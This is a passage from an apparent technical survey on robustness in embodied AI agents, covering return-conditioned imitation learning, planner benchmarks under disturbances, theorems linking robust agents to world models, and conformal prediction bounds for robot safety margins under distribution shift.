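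They prove that such a policy can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about the environment's random events:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, outcome)

The return of a gamble fails this test because a high return reveals that the gamble paid off. A later paper, *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), pointed out an error in the original theory. The corrected guarantee requires the policy to remember the whole history.

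The remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each run with an average over similar runs. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next state. In the gambling example, runs with the same action end up together, whether they won or lost. ESPER then labels each run with its cluster's average return and trains the policy on those labels. The table gives the best average scores over three training runs. The maximum score is 1. CQL is an algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

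| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A short version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's text gives its best score as only 0.2. In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold did not improve the Decision Transformer, while ESPER's results came closer to the requested returns. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it happens to find. *Dichotomy of Control* also restricts the policy to outcomes that its actions control, and did better than return-based imitation in highly random environments, but it can't combine the good parts of several mediocre runs.

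Imitating successes is safer when success is the real objective. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. But the gain may be tiny. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and the agent chose them equally often, imitation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1 percent of the possible gain. Imitation helps more when the agent's choices make a larger difference to success.

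The gambling example is consistent with this theorem. Imitating the runs that earned 1 raises the chance of earning 1 from 50 to 83 percent, but the average is still poor because "earned 1" doesn't account for the size of the losses. Russo shows the same effect with thresholds on the return. A moderately high threshold can speed up learning, but a very high one favors actions with erratic results over actions with good averages. Designers who filter training runs should therefore filter by the real objective and keep the failed runs to estimate how often each action goes wrong.

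### DynamicEnvPlan

Training on successful runs can work better if someone also corrects the planner's mistakes. *From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DynamicEnvPlan, a system that plans household tasks in simulation while the surroundings change. The planner issues one high-level action at a time, such as "open the refrigerator" or "grasp the cup". It receives the camera image, a map, a list of how objects relate to one another, and its last five observations, actions, reasons and results.

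The system includes three kinds of disturbance by default:

- A door or container opens or closes before the planner's next decision.
- An appliance switches on or off before the next decision.
- An action that should have worked fails.

Optional settings also move objects, make navigation fail or undo a completed placement. Each episode has at most one disturbance in the surroundings and one in an action, and the task must remain possible.

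DynaPlanner, a model with 4 billion parameters, is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns from simulated runs in which GPT-5.4 proposes actions while the system introduces disturbances. A second program with access to the simulator's hidden state replaces unsafe or pointless proposals. In the second stage, DynaPlanner proposes the actions itself and learns only from successful runs with disturbances. It gets no corrections during testing.

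The test set has 21 combinations of a task and a scene. The table also includes three much larger models that newer ones have superseded. The recovery score counts an invalid action as recovered if the planner soon takes a useful action and the episode succeeds. The last column shows how often a planner immediately repeated an invalid action.

| Planner | Success | Recovery | Repeated invalid actions |
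|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| DynaPlanner | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| DynaPlanner, first stage only | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| DynaPlanner before training | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

DynaPlanner and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed 16 of the 21 tasks, but their recovery scores were 0.69 and 0.36. GPT-5.4 succeeded more often than Qwen3.5 but had a lower recovery score. Success rate and recovery score can evidently rank planners differently, so neither can substitute for the other.

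The recovery score is hard to interpret, however, because it counts every invalid action in a failed episode as unrecovered. Suppose two planners each complete 16 tasks and recover from 9 invalid actions while doing so. If the first makes 4 invalid actions in its failed episodes and the second makes 16, their scores are 9/13 = 0.69 and 9/25 = 0.36. The whole difference could come from failed episodes. Counting recoveries from disturbances separately avoids part of this problem. DynaPlanner recovered from 26 of 35 disturbances, and 24 of those recoveries came at its next decision.

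The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for 16 successes in 21 tasks is wide, from 55 to 89 percent. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.01 for the improvement over the untrained model, but p = 0.11 for the improvement from the second stage alone. DynaPlanner succeeded in six of ten further validation tasks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded in seven. Across both sets, DynaPlanner completed 7 of 8 tasks when it had trained on both the task family and the type of scene, but 1 of 3 when both were new.

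In another comparison, three models started from the first-stage version and received the same amount of further training. The model trained on undisturbed runs scored 0.33 for success and 0.17 for recovery. Training on disturbed runs without corrections raised both scores to 0.43, and adding corrections raised them to 0.76 and 0.69. This fits Russo's analysis, since a planner that imitates only its own successes learns little about actions it rarely takes, and corrections can supply those actions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 0.52 to 0.85 over the two stages, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve, completing 3 of 21 tasks after each stage.

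Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 without the map and object relations, and to zero without the memory of the last five steps. A planner with no record of its recent steps can't distinguish a first attempt from a third, and it may be unable to identify which parts of the task are finished. The text describes this as a test of DynaPlanner, but the table's label and starting score match the GPT-5.4 planner.

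Retries can fix most of the disturbances in this test. A forced failure affects a single action, and a closed door can be reopened. The default test uses the same kinds of disturbance as training, and none of them is a lasting fault such as a weak gripper. The plans are also short. The group with the longest plans has only four tasks, each with six to nine actions in its reference solution, and DynaPlanner completed three of them. This is too little evidence to predict how DynaPlanner would do on a plan of 20 steps.

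### Random outcomes in DualTHOR

The simulator *DualTHOR* (2025) randomizes the results of actions by two-armed humanoid robots. A container may open fully, open halfway, turn out to be locked or not move at all. An object may break when the robot picks it up, and a liquid may spill. These outcomes require different responses. If nothing happens, the robot can repeat the action, but pulling again on a locked cabinet is pointless. If a cup breaks, the robot has to find another.

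*Towards Proprioception-Aware Embodied Planning for Dual-Arm Humanoid Robots* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used the simulator to compare two planners. DAG-Plan uses GPT-4o and represents the task as a graph, while Proprio-MLLM is a smaller model trained to take the robot's posture into account. The researchers set the success rate of individual actions to 100, 50 or 20 percent, and tested each planner with and without a reflection prompt meant to help it replan. The table shows the percentage of tasks requiring both arms that each planner completed.

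| Planner | Actions succeed 100% | Actions succeed 50% | Actions succeed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprio-MLLM | 63.2 | 51.6 | 36.5 |
| Proprio-MLLM, no reflection | 56.4 | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| DAG-Plan | 41.5 | 20.3 | 15.5 |
| DAG-Plan, no reflection | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.3 |

Without retries, a five-action plan would succeed only 3 percent of the time if each action succeeded half of the time. Proprio-MLLM's 51.6 percent success rate therefore suggests that it often recovers from failed actions. Some failures at the lowest level may be unavoidable, because each episode in the main tests ends after 50 steps. If each action succeeds 20 percent of the time and the robot can repeat every failed action, it finishes a six-action plan within 50 steps 95 percent of the time, but a ten-action plan only 56 percent of the time. Broken objects lower these figures.

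The planners differ both in how well they plan and in how well they cope with random failures. When the action success rate fell from 100 to 50 percent, Proprio-MLLM kept 82 percent of its successes and DAG-Plan kept 49 percent. Reflection raised Proprio-MLLM's success by 13 percentage points at the middle action success rate, but it also added 7 points when every action worked. About half of the 13-point gain may therefore come from better planning in general, which a tester would miss without the comparison at 100 percent.

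## What robustness shows about an agent's model of the world

A planner for two-armed robots may have learned what its actions can lead to if it keeps most of its successes when half of its actions fail. But a robot that just repeats every failed action could also pass many of those tests. Several theorems describe when an agent's results prove that it contains a model of its world. They make assumptions about how well the agent performs, not about its architecture, so they also apply to policies with no built-in world model.

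### From known shifts to a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model is a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. It can be used to predict the effects of interventions, which a list of correlations can't. For example, wet-floor signs and slippery floors occur together, but a causal model of the two would correctly predict that removing the sign doesn't dry the floor.

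The shifts in the theorem are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. An agent that copes with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones by ignoring this information, so the conclusion applies to it too.

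The proof looks for the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. The two delivery routes from the discussion of robustness criteria can illustrate this. The short route succeeds with probability 0.95 on normal floors and 0.60 on slippery ones, and the long route with 0.85 and 0.82. Suppose mopping leaves the lobby floor slippery with an unknown probability p. An evaluator who knows the four success rates can work out p from the robot's choices:

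1. The evaluator defines two worlds. In the first, a cleaner mops the floor. In the second, someone makes sure that the floor is dry.
2. The robot learns that the first world applies with probability q and the second otherwise. The floor is then slippery with probability pq.
3. The evaluator raises q from zero until the robot switches from the short route to the long one. The best route changes when pq reaches 0.3125.
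4. If the robot switches at q = 0.39, then p = 0.3125/0.39, or about 0.80.

Repeating the procedure in a world without mopping gives the probability that the floor is slippery there. If the two probabilities differ, mopping affects whether the floor is slippery. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the agent's success and work backward in this way to recover the whole graph.

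Small errors in the robot's choices make the estimate less precise. If the robot may pick a route that is up to one percentage point worse than the best (its regret), it could switch anywhere between q = 0.35 and q = 0.43, and the evaluator would infer a value of p between 0.73 and 0.89. In the theorem, the estimate's error grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

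The assumptions are demanding, because the agent must have low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. Even LIBERO-Plus covers only seven kinds of change. The best decision must also depend on the conditions, and the agent's decision must not influence the conditions that determine its success. This covers choosing a route in advance but not steering a robot step by step. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could be extended to such tasks, and that robustness to fewer shifts would require less causal knowledge.

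The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If slippery floors and warning signs always occur together in a robot's logs, we can't tell from the logs alone which causes the other. Without further assumptions or data from interventions, no training method can guarantee good decisions when someone forgets to put up the sign.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees the true state. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal, the agent's success probability is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

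|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if P is 0.5, and at most 0.015 if P is 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be good at long tasks without a useful estimate of a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals, but the size of the transition probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

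Success at many goals is weaker evidence of a causal world model than success under many shifts. To plan for any goal in a fixed building, a robot needs to know how likely the next state is to have both a slippery floor and a warning sign, but not which caused the other. It does need to know this when someone moves the sign. A robot that can carry out any instruction in one building may therefore fail in a building where the causes have changed.

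In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater length n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model from an agent.

### Random policies and hidden states

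The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For random policies, the failure rate δ must be below one half. The goals in the proof offer two alternatives whose best success probabilities add up to one, so an agent that picks between them by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. Its failure rate never exceeds one half, even though its choices contain no information. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

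The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually try the relevant action in the relevant state n times, whether or not it can tell. Only the first choice, between the two alternatives, requires knowledge. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might need no model. For instance, a robot whose camera shows the same gray image everywhere can't affect whether it reaches a gray image. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. Most robots have deadlines and receive their goals as images or instructions, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

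### A model recovered from bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret and also allows random policies. The construction turns each transition probability into a series of bets. Suppose the delivery robot stands at the start of a polished stretch of floor, and the command "forward" takes it to the far end with probability P = 0.9:

1. The robot gets the goal of trying this command from this position n = 100 times.
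2. Before it starts, it has to bet on the result. One first action commits it to "at most k successes" and another to "more than k successes".
3. The evaluator repeats the question for every k from 0 to 100 and records q_k, the probability that the robot bets on "at most k".
4. The estimate is P̂ = (1/n) × ( Σ (1 − q_k) − 1/2 ), limited to values between 0 and 1.

A perfect agent bets on "more than k" for the 90 values of k from 0 to 89, so the estimate is 89.5/100 = 0.895. The evaluator needs to see only the robot's first choices, not the 100 attempts.

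To link the estimate to regret, let m be the distance between the better bet's success probability and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success probability, is then

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

When k is close to 90, both bets are about equally good, so a wrong choice costs little and reveals little. The number of such close bets grows only with √n, so they make up a shrinking share of the total. On all other bets, a wrong choice is costly, so low regret means few wrong choices. If bets with m below a margin γ count as close, averaging over all transitions gives

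mean |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√n + (mean regret)/c + a term of order 1/n

with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For γ = 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. If the mean regret is 0.05 and we ignore the smallest term, the bound is about 0.25 for n = 100 and 0.09 for n = 10,000. The first term falls from 0.173 to 0.017, but the second stays at 0.075. Since c is always below 1, the bound can't fall below the mean regret, however long the goals are. An agent with a mean regret of 0.05 could fail completely on one goal in twenty, which the guarantee that Richens and colleagues require rules out.

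### When most transitions never happen

The average in this bound covers every combination of state, action and next state, most of which are impossible, such as a robot getting from the lobby to the third floor in one step. For each state and action, the probabilities of the S next states add up to one, so their average is 1/S, or 0.05 with 20 states. A useless model that gives every transition a probability of zero therefore has a mean error of 0.05, which is lower than both bounds calculated above.

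Nayebi also gives a sharper bound, whose first term depends on P(1 − P) and is close to zero for transitions that are almost impossible or almost certain. But the regret term stays at 0.075, which is too large to exclude the useless model.

The low regret may also be weak evidence of a model. An agent could always bet on "at most k" and then move at random until it has made its n attempts. It would win every bet on impossible transitions. For a transition with probability P, it would bet wrongly on roughly a fraction P of the values of k. Its mean regret would therefore be at most 1/S, or 0.05 with 20 states and 0.001 with 1,000 states, even though it has learned nothing about the dynamics. Low mean regret is evidence of a model only if it is well below 1/S or if the tests concentrate on transitions that are neither impossible nor certain. For hidden states, Nayebi requires a mix of tests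 in which each of the two bets is sometimes clearly right, which excludes agents that always make the same bet.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Requiring an agent to do well on every goal is also unrealistic, because small shortfalls compound over a long plan. An agent that achieves a subgoal with 99 percent of the best possible probability manages only 37 percent of the best possible on a goal that repeats it 100 times. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if an agent isn't optimal and its actions depend only on the present state and the goal, then no upper limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every length.

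Their alternative is to certify individual transitions. For each one, the agent chooses between producing it exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in n attempts. The value of r at which its choice changes gives the estimate. For a certified transition with failure rate δ below one half, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.037. A designer could use the method to check the few transitions a task depends on, such as braking near the stairs, without requiring an accurate model of the whole building.

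Certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logs, because the algorithm checks whether that value fits the agent's choices. Certification therefore can't discover unknown dynamics. The check also partly explains why certified transitions had smaller errors than others in the experiments.

Lu and colleagues then tested the method in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took nearly optimal paths. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This agent planned its paths with an explicit model, so the test confirms that the planner depends on accurate transitions. It doesn't show that the method works for a policy whose model is hidden in a network.

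### Planning without a built-in model

Experiments on a network's internal activity provide a different kind of evidence. DRC, the Sokoban network, was trained on a single task, so the theorems about many goals or shifts don't apply to it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets the result influence its actions.

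The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better with the network's activity than with the board alone, so the network had computed much of this information itself. Together, the predictions for all squares formed paths that connected boxes to targets.

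While the network was computing, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in several places at once. In one example, the network first formed a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Changing these plans also redirected the player. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

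This is strong evidence that a network can learn to predict and plan without a separate world model, but not that it is robust, because every push in Sokoban has a fixed result and the rules never change. If boxes started sliding two squares, the network might keep forming plans for the old rules.

### A learned model of the robot's own motion

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) examined a policy trained in a simulator that reproduced how a real wheeled robot accelerates and brakes. The policy drives the robot using a camera, range sensors and two estimates of the robot's position, and chooses among 28 combinations of speed and turning rate. On the real robot, it reached its goal in 92.5 percent of episodes. The same kind of policy, trained in a simulator where speeds changed instantly, succeeded in 10 percent.

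The researchers suspected that the policy had learned something like a Kalman filter, which predicts the robot's new position from its last command, then corrects the prediction with sensor readings. To test this, they changed the simulated robot's damping, response time and top speed, and separately added noise to the position readings from its wheels. They put these changes on a common scale by measuring how far each one moved the robot from its usual path over five seconds of identical commands.

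Noise in the wheel readings did the most harm, but changes in response time and damping did almost as much. This is consistent with a policy that combines predictions with sensor readings. It doesn't by itself prove that the policy makes predictions, because a simple controller tuned to one response time can also fail when the robot responds more slowly.

A probe of the policy's memory provides further support. In unfamiliar buildings, it predicted the robot's position over about the next six seconds without later observations, with an average error of 0.77 meters. A second probe had an error of 0.44 meters, but it also received the goal and the command given just before each predicted position, which reveals part of the future path. The memory therefore contains information about where the robot is heading, and predicting this requires a plan and some knowledge of how the robot moves.

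Janny and colleagues also trained a policy in varied dynamics and gave it the true values of the changed parameters, and this policy recovered much of the lost performance. A robot outside the simulator would have to estimate these values, as Rapid Motor Adaptation does from recent motion.

### Why a model is not enough

The theorems show that robust agents have models, but having a model doesn't guarantee robustness. Richens and Everitt prove a partial converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any known shift. The agent still has to find out what has changed and calculate the new policy. A robot whose model still has the old response time may brake too late, even though the model was accurate in training.

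An agent can also have the right information without using it, as with the rotation signals in the person-following policies. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem concerns information encoded in the policy and does not show that the agent plans with it. Conversely, an agent with an accurate model may perform badly because it plans badly. For this reason, when a transition fails certification, Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agent's model of it.

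Stored information can also hurt performance under normal conditions. The navigation robot reached its goal in every run in one set of real-world tests when the researchers cleared its memory within two meters of the goal, but in only 40 percent of runs without this reset. They attribute the difference to the task defining the goal as fixed coordinates relative to the starting point.

### What an evaluator can infer

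Good results imply a model only to the extent that different test conditions require different actions. A robot that always drives slowly may succeed on both wet and dry floors without distinguishing them. The tests are more informative if the robot has to drive fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones.

The most useful pairs of conditions look the same at the moment of decision but differ in what happened before. Suppose a robot sees the same hallway in two runs, and its chance of stopping within a meter is 0.25 if its wheels have just slipped and 0.75 if they have gripped. If the robot's memory is the same in both runs, it has to bet the same way on whether it will stop. It then wins half of the time on average, when it could have won three-quarters of the time, which is a regret of one third. Nayebi proves more generally that if regret is low enough on such pairs, the agent's memory must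 differ between the two histories. The proof applies whether the information is in a separate world model or spread across a recurrent network.

If a robot accepts goals, an evaluator can also estimate the probabilities behind its choices. The robot chooses between the hallway and an alternative with a known success probability λ, and the evaluator varies λ to find where the choice changes. The evaluator needs several values because a robot that gives the hallway a 0.6 chance of success and one that gives it 0.9 would make the same choice at λ = 0.5. With K evenly spaced values of λ, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2 × (mean regret) + 1/(4K²). For ten values and a mean regret of 0.01, the typical error could be as large as 0.15. The method assumes that the robot chooses only by its chance of success. If it avoids the hallway because that route is slow,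 the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it expects to fail there.

Applying any of these bounds requires knowing that the agent's regret is low, which in turn requires knowing the best possible result. This usually takes an accurate simulator or long measurements. If the agent has a separate world model, it is easier to compare the model's predictions with what happens. The bets are more useful when the evaluator can't inspect the policy's internal workings.

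None of the theorems implies that an agent's model includes distinctions the tests never require. For example, if every slippery floor in the tests was wet with water, a robot that treats spilled oil like water would still pass every test.

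## Guarantees when test and deployment conditions differ

Good test results may not carry over to untested conditions such as spilled oil. An assessor deciding whether to approve a robot therefore needs a limit on its prediction errors and a description of the conditions in which that limit holds. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates such a limit from past errors. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

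### From past errors to a safety margin

Suppose engineers record 99 delivery rounds and note the largest error in the robot's predicted position during each one. They sort these 99 scores from smallest to largest. If the next round resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. If the 90th score is 0.3 meters, then 0.3 meters is the bound for the next round. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. For n past scores and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the kth smallest score, where

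k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For δ = 0.1, the method needs at least nine scores, because with fewer, k is larger than n. The rule requires only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent rounds in the same conditions satisfy this. The error distribution can have any shape.

The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 rounds that the engineers might have recorded. The true probability varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, allow for this variation by choosing a higher score. With 1,000 rounds, they would use roughly the 94th percentile to be 95 percent sure of covering at least 90 percent of future rounds.

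A planner uses the bound as a safety margin. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from people, and the bound on the error in their predicted positions is 0.3 meters, the planner accepts only paths that stay at least 0.8 meters from every predicted position. Each score is the largest error in a round, so the bound covers all steps of the round together. If each of ten steps had its own bound that held 90 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all ten bounds would hold in only about 35 percent of rounds.

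*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies this method to a robot with unknown dynamics, using scores that measure the mismatch between the model and reality. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) puts a similar margin around the predictions of a latent world model. Its guarantee applies to a trajectory that resembles the calibration trajectories (those that supplied the past scores), but not to all of the planner's candidates at once. If the margin fails for 10 percent of trajectories and the planner compares 256 candidates, it may fail for about 26 of them. The planner may favor these candidates because an overly optimistic prediction makes a plan look better. Engineers should therefore calibrate on plans the planner selected.

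### How much coverage a change can cost

Coverage is the probability that an error stays within the bound. Suppose the calibration rounds took place on dry floors, but the robot now also drives on wet ones. The total variation distance ρ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The score S stays within the bound C" is one such event, so

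P_new(S ≤ C) ≥ P_old(S ≤ C) − ρ ≥ 1 − δ − ρ

With ρ = 0.05, a 90 percent guarantee drops to 85 percent. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version of this result.

The actual loss of coverage may be smaller. If 5 percent of rounds take place on wet floors where the bound always fails, and the rest are as before, coverage falls from 90 percent to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent. A change that makes the errors smaller would raise coverage.

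The loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of scores changes, not on how much the camera images change. New wallpaper can make every image different from the old ones, so that the total variation distance between the image distributions is 1, while the prediction errors hardly change. Total variation can also exaggerate a change in the scores themselves. If the old errors were always whole millimeters and a new sensor adds half a millimeter to each, no old value recurs and the distance is again 1. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance still limits the loss of coverage, and it would be small for the new sensor if the errors were spread over many values.

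### Widening the bound

Robust conformal prediction keeps the guarantee at 90 percent by using a larger bound. The guarantee then holds for every distribution of scores within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution, much as a robust decision process covers an uncertainty set. For a total variation distance of up to 0.05, the engineers would use the 95th smallest of their 99 scores as the bound instead of the 90th.

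The permitted distance ρ must be smaller than the permitted failure probability δ. If both are 0.1, the shift alone could cause every failure the guarantee allows, so no finite bound is enough. The number of calibration rounds needed grows as ρ approaches δ. For δ = 0.1, it is 9 with no shift, 19 for ρ = 0.05 and 99 for ρ = 0.09.

Another version of the method allows every error to grow by up to a fixed amount, such as 5 centimeters, and also allows a fraction ρ of the errors to change arbitrarily. Engineers then set the bound at a higher percentile and add the fixed amount.

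In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested robust conformal prediction on simulated drones flying between obstacles. The drones had a reference speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. For a single drone in a swarm of five, the estimated distance between the calibration and test scores was 0.172. Coverage over 50 repetitions centered above the 80 percent target. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance using the test data, so this result confirms that the correction works when the distance is known. But a speed change of less than 2 percent was enough to make a 90 percent guarantee impossible with this method.

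### Recomputing the bound for new conditions

A bound wide enough for every condition can make a robot too cautious to pass anyone. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, recompute it for the conditions that the robot observes. Their simulated vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles:

1. The vehicle briefly watches the obstacles and measures their average sideways speed.
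2. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces 500 to 1,000 prediction errors typical of that speed.
3. The program computes a conformal bound from these errors and widens it to allow for differences between generated and real errors.
4. Model-predictive control finds a path that stays safe for every obstacle position within the bound.

Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments where the obstacles headed for increasingly different positions across the corridor. They trained the diffusion model on five of them and aimed for 90 percent coverage in all ten. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, a fixed bound from the original conditions led to frequent safety violations. A bound based on the model's generated errors also led to violations when it was not widened. Replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage had fallen. With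 the widened bound, the vehicle was almost perfectly safe and coverage reached the target in every environment.

The result depends on knowing how much to widen the bound. Rahaman and colleagues either estimated the distance from test data or calculated a limit on it from the diffusion model's errors on a small validation set. For conditions without data, they propose combining data from the most similar recorded conditions. Four of the five environments left out of training lay between the training environments, and the fifth was just beyond them, so the experiment provides little evidence about new kinds of change. The change must also be detectable from the observed quantity. If the obstacles braked differently but kept the same sideways speed, the model would generate the wrong errors.

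The guarantee also requires the planner to find an acceptable path at every step, which may be impossible in a crowd. Each planning step took less than half a second, but the simulated controller uses steps of an eighth of a second, so the method may need to be faster for a real vehicle.

### When the margin changes the data

People react to robots, an effect that Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose engineers calibrate a robot that keeps two meters away from everyone. People ignore it and walk predictably, so the prediction errors are small. If the engineers then reduce the margin to half a meter, the robot passes close to people, who step aside unexpectedly, and the errors grow. The calibration data no longer applies because the smaller margin changed how the robot behaves and therefore how people react. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*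 (2026) describes the same problem for groups of interacting agents.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a large margin that they assume is safe and reduce it gradually. After each set of runs, they calculate the conformal bound q for the present margin r. The next margin has to satisfy

r_next ≥ q + κ |r_next − r|

where κ limits how much a change of one meter in the margin can increase the errors. If r = 2 meters, q = 0.8 meters and κ = 0.25, the smallest safe margin is (0.8 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.04 meters. An engineer who simply adopted the new bound of 0.8 meters would have no allowance for people's reactions to the closer robot. The margin provably settles down if κ is below one third, the calibration is accurate and a stable margin exists.

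In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this rule reduced the margin to about 0.78 meters while keeping coverage at 90 percent. Using each new bound directly made coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds, and it recovered only once the margin had stabilized. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, every method avoided collisions, probably because the other aircraft had learned to avoid them too. The method still depends on κ, and engineers may have to estimate from data how strongly people react.

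### A shift larger than the permitted one

The hardest part of using robust conformal prediction is showing that the real shift is small enough. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two simulated cars. One drove through hallways using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and the other drove on a race track with other vehicles. A monitor predicted each car's path five steps ahead and raised an alarm if a collision seemed possible. The target coverage was 90 percent, and the permitted shift was the largest that the method and the amount of calibration data allowed.

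| Condition | Permitted shift | Estimated shift | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, nominal | 0.08 | 0.142 | 92% | 41% |
| Hallway, five lidar beams missing | 0.08 | 0.209 | 88% | 37% |
| Hallway, strongest lidar noise | 0.08 | 0.243 | 72% | 37% |
| Race track, nominal | 0.03 | 0.159 | 83% | 52% |
| Race track, up to five other vehicles | 0.03 | 0.454 | 64% | 39% |

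In all ten conditions that Lin and colleagues tested, the estimated shift exceeded the permitted shift. The guarantee's assumption therefore failed even in the two nominal conditions, where the data was supposed to be unshifted. Part of the estimated shift in those two conditions may be estimation error, because two small samples from the same distribution never match exactly. The calibration scores also came from one random moment in each run, whereas the monitor made predictions throughout the run.

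The robust method's coverage is suspiciously low. A wider bound should cover at least as many cases as a narrower one computed from the same scores, but here it covered far fewer. Lin and colleagues do not explain this, so these figures are poor evidence about robust conformal prediction in general. The ordinary method's results are more plausible, since it never lost more coverage than the estimated total variation distance allows.

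### Adjusting the bound during operation

Lin and colleagues propose adaptive conformal prediction, which needs no limit on the shift. It keeps adjusting the failure level δₜ that it uses to compute the bound:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the bound, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The level is therefore stable when one prediction in ten is a miss.

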